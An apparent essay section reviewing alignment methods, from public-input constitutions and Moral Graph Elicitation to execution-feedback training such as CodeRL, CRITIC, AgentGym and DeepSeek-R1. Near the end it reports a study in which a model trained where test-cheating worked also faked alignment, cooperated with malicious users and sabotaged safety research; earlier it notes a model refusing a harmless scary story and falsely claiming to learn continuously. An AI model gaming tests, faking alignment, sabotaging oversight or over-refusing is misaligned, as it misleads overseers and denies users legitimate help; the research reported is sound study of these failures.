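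Some of their sample answers are more worrying. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused a user's request for a scary story. Another principle favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data. The other model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. Huang and colleagues offer these answers as evidence that behaviour followed the constitution. In both cases, however, the model satisfied the wording of a rule in a way its supporters probably did not intend, and its second answer was false despite several principles on honesty. These are isolated examples, and the project did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated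 how closely such models follow a specific principle.

### Interviews instead of votes

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that statements with broad support tend to be vague. They cite the public constitution's instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, GPT-4 interviews people one at a time about a specific case, such as a Christian girl who asks a chatbot for advice about an abortion. If a participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about choices they have made and what they focused on. It then drafts a "values card", a list of considerations such as whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience. The participant edits the card until it seems right.

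GPT-4 also writes short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants then say whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers add a link between the two values for that context. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results, then ranks the values. A value rises further if participants judged it wiser than a value that they also judged wiser than others.

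Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, on three divisive questions. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result had 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The researchers ran Polis consultations for comparison, and their method scored higher on every relevant survey question.

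Klingefjord and colleagues' main argument against voting is that it returns the average view, when some people know more about a situation than others. "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often expressed by participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This is suggestive, but it is one value on one question. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect how persuasive the story was. They acknowledge the risk of model bias. They did not train a model on the results, so they could not test whether richer values produce better behaviour than a list of principles.

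OpenAI supported this work through Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that invited prototypes for helping a representative group of people agree on rules for AI.

### Is a thousand people enough?

Besides warning about scale, Cao and colleagues worry that small groups may hold unusual values and that opinions on the internet may not represent those of most people. The second concern applies less to these two American projects than to data scraped from social media, because both projects recruited people to match the population.

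Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on only some of the statements, so the results are less precise than the three-point margin of error that a random sample of 1,000 can give for a national percentage. The 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 140 per statement, with perhaps 50 from the smaller opinion group. If 85% of those 50 agree, the margin of error is about ten points, so chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included. More voters would help, as long as they did not add statements just as quickly. The researchers moderated, merged and reworded statements by hand, and that work would limit the size of the exercise long before the voting did.

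Surveying more Americans would not make the sample represent other countries. One of the 21 starting statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. The public constitution never mentions them, and its nearest principle concerns accepting people of different races, religions and backgrounds. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. So on this point, consulting one country's public produced a narrower document than the company's staff had written. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise say it is not yet known how their method would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

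### Does public input reach the models people use?

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its deployed model. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from a simple list of principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Expert reviewers can improve a document, but their approval doesn't show how widely the public would endorse it.

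OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) went further in consulting the public, with a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, so the 80% doesn't measure support for the Spec alone.

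OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed amendments. A reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher separately read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI notes that the manual method will not work well with many more participants, and that heavy automation could make the process seem less legitimate. Cao and colleagues expected this kind of trouble at larger scale.

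OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They weighed risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as mass political manipulation, and the participants did not vote on the final wording. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec guides training and evaluation, so public input can influence deployed models. That input is advisory, since the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on.

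## Learning from results: code tests, tools and simulated worlds

Execution feedback involves less interpretation than rules from a public consultation, which reach a model only through another model's reading of them. A computer can run a program and report what happened. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used such reports to train a code-writing model at Salesforce. The model's scores are now of historical interest, but later methods kept much of the design.

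### Four outcomes and a critic

Le and colleagues trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on APPS. APPS contains 10,000 programming problems from coding websites, half of them reserved for testing the model. Each problem has an average of about 21 unit tests, which pair an input with the correct output. The model first imitates correct solutions, then writes its own programs, which the software runs against the unit tests. Each program receives one of four rewards.

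| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Most early programs fail, so these rewards alone would punish nearly everything the model writes. Le and colleagues therefore compare each program with a baseline, which is the program the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token (a word or symbol). They also train a smaller model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. The critic's predictions spread the single reward over the program's tokens. Token $t$ gets the weight

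$$(r - r_b)\,q_t,$$

where $r$ is the program's reward, $r_b$ is the baseline's reward, and $q_t$ is the probability that the critic gives, at that token, to the outcome that actually occurred. Training makes tokens with positive weights more likely and tokens with negative weights less likely.

Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list. The model's program sets "largest so far" to 0, then loops through the list and updates the value whenever it finds a bigger number. This works for 3, 8, 5. For −4, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2, so the program fails a test and gets a reward of −0.3. If the baseline program passed every test, for a reward of 1, the difference is −1.3. Suppose the critic gives "fails a test" a probability of 0.9 at the token 0 and 0.2 at the token that opens the loop. Multiplying these by the difference gives weights of −1.17 and −0.26, so training discourages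 the bad starting value much more than the harmless loop.

If the baseline program had failed to compile, the difference would be +0.7, and training would make the same faulty program more likely, because a program that runs and gives some wrong answers is better than one that doesn't run. The faulty 0 would then get the largest increase in probability, because the critic marks the tokens most closely tied to the outcome, whether or not the outcome was an improvement.

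CodeRL solved 2.69% of the APPS test problems with one attempt at each and 20.98% with 1,000 attempts, both records at the time. OpenAI's Codex, which was 16 times larger but not trained on APPS, scored 0.92% and 7.87%.

Learning from test results accounts for only a small part of this. In a like-for-like comparison, better pretraining raised the one-attempt score from 1.30% to 2.00%, and learning from test results then raised it to 2.20%. The 1,000-attempt score also includes a repair stage, in which the system revises its programs after seeing how they do on the example tests in the problem description. Without that stage, the score is 17.78%. The critic helped, since the one-attempt score was 1.62% when every token received the same reward, lower than before reinforcement learning began.

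Running a program takes little compute, so one problem can yield any number of graded attempts. But people had written the problems and their tests, along with an average of 23 correct programs per problem. CodeRL saved the labour of judging each new program, though someone still had to specify what a correct program does, and the training set had only 5,000 such specifications.

### Correcting an answer without training the model

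Cao and colleagues discuss CodeRL under the same heading as inference-time correction, in which a model uses feedback to revise one answer but its weights don't change. If someone asks the same question again, the model starts from the same mistake. Inference-time correction doesn't count as alignment under the survey's own definition.

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), for example, a model answers a factual question, writes a search query, reads up to 400 characters from the top web page, criticises its answer and writes a new one. It repeats this up to three times, or until the answer stops changing. For mathematics, the model writes a program and a code interpreter returns the result or an error message. People supply a few worked examples in the prompt.

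To find out how much the tools contribute, Gou and colleagues also had the model criticise itself without them. These are ChatGPT's scores, in per cent:

| Task | First answer | Self-criticism only | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (AmbigNQ) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

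Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial. The results on factual questions support this, since a search can supply a fact the model lacks. The math results are less convincing, because self-criticism alone produced most of the gain. An interpreter can show that a program crashed or returned 14, but not whether the program represents the word problem correctly.

The model also sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. When Gou and colleagues let it revise only the wrong answers, its mathematics score rose to 83.9%. This requires knowing the right answers beforehand, and users normally don't know them.

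*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) also found that improvement depends on the quality of the check. Its models explain their own code, look at the results of running it and fix it. This improved accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, but by only 2–3% on a database task without them.

Correction can still contribute to training. CodeRL's repair model learned from faulty programs that the main model had written during reinforcement learning, paired with correct solutions. The same error message can be used to correct a program or to train a model, so whether a method counts as training depends on what developers do with the feedback.

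### Learning when to use a tool

A model that can call a calculator may use it even for sums it would get right alone, and each call risks picking the wrong tool or entering the wrong numbers. Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, trained models to be selective about when they use tools. The tools were a calculator, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering model and a translation model.

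They first let an untrained model answer every question. They labelled the questions it got right as needing no tool. For the rest, ChatGPT wrote a suitable tool call, which became the label. The model learned to imitate these labels, but on most tasks it then relied on tools too heavily.

In the second stage, Qiao and colleagues took five responses to each question, four from other models and one from the labels. They ranked the labelled response first, then correct answers whose use of tools matched the label, then other correct answers, then wrong ones. The loss penalises the model whenever it finds a lower-ranked response more probable than a higher-ranked one:

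$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j),$$

where $r$ is a response's score and $p$ is its average log-probability per token. After this stage the model used tools less on most tasks and answered more accurately. Averaged over eight datasets, Vicuna-7B scored 33.4% when trained never to use tools, 38.7% when trained always to use them, and 42.4% with the selective method. Training on all the tasks together raised this to 46.9%.

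Qiao and colleagues call the second stage "reinforcement learning with execution feedback", which overstates what the method does. They collected the responses in advance, so the model doesn't try a tool, see what happens and adjust. The ranking depends on known correct answers to mark the responses and to decide which questions need a tool. For those questions, the top-ranked response is a tool call that ChatGPT wrote. Two of the four tools are also trained models, so much of the signal comes from other models, as it does in Stable Alignment.

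### A language model in a grid world

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to learning by trial and error. The team adapted BabyAI, a simple world of square rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors, so that a language model could play it in text. The model reads a goal, such as "pick up the red box", and a description of what lies ahead, such as a yellow box two steps left and one step forward. It then chooses one of six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle.

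The model doesn't compose its command freely. The software computes how probable the model finds the wording of each command, rescales the six probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one. If the model reaches the goal after $N$ steps, it earns

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{N}{H},$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. Every earlier step earns nothing. With a limit of 100 steps, success after 20 is worth 0.82 and success after 90 is worth 0.19, so the reward favours short routes. Carta and colleagues multiplied it by 20 during training to strengthen the signal. No person or model grades any move, and the software generates new rooms at random, so the supply of episodes is limited mainly by computing time.

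They trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter model from Google, for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks. It succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version with almost none of its language training still succeeded in less than 20% of episodes at the end. Flan-T5's language training therefore made the environment's sparse reward far more useful. The model mastered going to objects and picking them up, but found no reliable way to unlock doors, which requires finding the key of the right colour and discovering what "toggle" does.

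Learning by trial and error also worked better than imitation. On the task of going to an object, Flan-T5 succeeded 82% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 73% for a copy trained to imitate the same number of moves by a perfect player.

### Do the skills carry over?

Cao and colleagues worry that simulated worlds offer too few actions and that researchers study each world separately, so a model trained in one may fail in another. Carta and colleagues tested parts of these concerns. When they varied the number of commands from three to nine, adding useless ones such as "sleep" and "think", Flan-T5 learned just as well. This is mildly reassuring, but nine commands are very few compared with what a robot could do.

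New nouns such as "tree" did no harm, and invented objects such as a "faze dax" lowered the success rate by only 13%. But when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell by 87%, to 0.12. In French, on the simplest task, it fell to 0.02, well below the 0.30 expected from random choice. Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The training had tied the skill to particular phrases, so a narrow set of actions can limit generalisation even when its size causes no trouble.

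*AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) connected separate simulated worlds by putting 14 environments, with 89 types of task, behind a common text interface. The environments include online shopping, housework, word games, database queries and BabyAI. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first imitated 6,130 successful attempts by crowdworkers and stronger models such as GPT-4 Turbo. It then tried a wider set of instructions in 11 of the environments. Four times, Xi and colleagues kept its complete successes and retrained the model on them and the original examples.

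| Environment | Imitation, small set | Imitation, large set | Small set, then own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| ALFWorld (housework) | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 |
| Wordle (word game) | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |

In the first three environments, the model's own attempts helped more than a larger set of expert examples, but in SciWorld and Wordle the expert examples helped much more. A likely reason is that the method learns only from complete successes, so a model that rarely wins at Wordle has little to learn from.

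Xi and colleagues also found that new tasks improved the model much more than repeated attempts at old ones. When the model practised only on the instructions it had already imitated, its shopping score rose from 66.5 to 70.0, compared with 77.0 when it practised on the wider set. Making three attempts at each instruction instead of one added only 1.5 points. Someone has to write the new tasks, though, and GPT-4 wrote some of them for the environments with few instructions.

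These results don't resolve the concern the survey raises about separate sandboxes. Xi and colleagues tested the model on new instructions in the same 11 environments where it had trained. One model can evidently learn many environments at once, but the experiment doesn't show that it could handle a new one. The social games in the study by He and colleagues did include unfamiliar ones, and the skills carried over to those for a while but faded as training continued.

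### From unit tests to verifiable rewards

In 2025 the approach became central to model development. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. For programming problems, a compiler ran the answer against test cases. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

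R1-Zero has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The average reward serves the same purpose as CodeRL's baseline program. If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. As a model improves, its developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems with checkable answers, however easy the checking is.

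DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for this stage because it expected a model to exploit them in large-scale training. It still used them to train the final R1 for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule can check.

In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026), Srivastava and Aggarwal likewise report that verifiable rewards improve step-by-step reasoning where a program can check the result, while RLHF remains dominant for alignment with human preferences. They attribute the advantage for reasoning to a mismatch in ordinary fine-tuning, where the model is trained to continue other people's correct solutions but in use must continue its own, errors included. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and rewards the complete solution. They also list reward hacking among the problems that persist,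 so replacing a reward model with a program has not removed it.

### Does passing a test show alignment?

Le and colleagues write that CodeRL improves a model's alignment with the user's intent. Carta and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a match between a model's knowledge and the world it acts in. A model can be aligned in either of these senses, or under the survey's wide definition, without being honest.

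A test result is an incomplete measure even of programming. Le and colleagues found that programs passed the example tests in a problem description considerably more often than the hidden tests, which cover more unusual cases. They also note that another benchmark, MBPP, includes its three tests in the prompt, which may occasionally lead a model to write the expected outputs into the program. They warn that a model trained on public code may reproduce its security flaws. A test that checks only outputs would pass a program with such a flaw.

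More and better tests would catch many of these failures. It is harder to tell whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also learns anything else from doing so. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked.

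The model learned to cheat on tests, and its behaviour also worsened on unrelated tasks. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and, as a coding agent, sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like evaluations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent, so a developer who checked only conversations could have missed the problem.

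The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover it unaided. But it shows that a flawed test can do harm beyond letting a bad program through. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied both worked as remedies. So did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread into wider misbehaviour. The tests and rewards were the same with and without that instruction, so what the model learned from them depended partly on how its developers had described the task.
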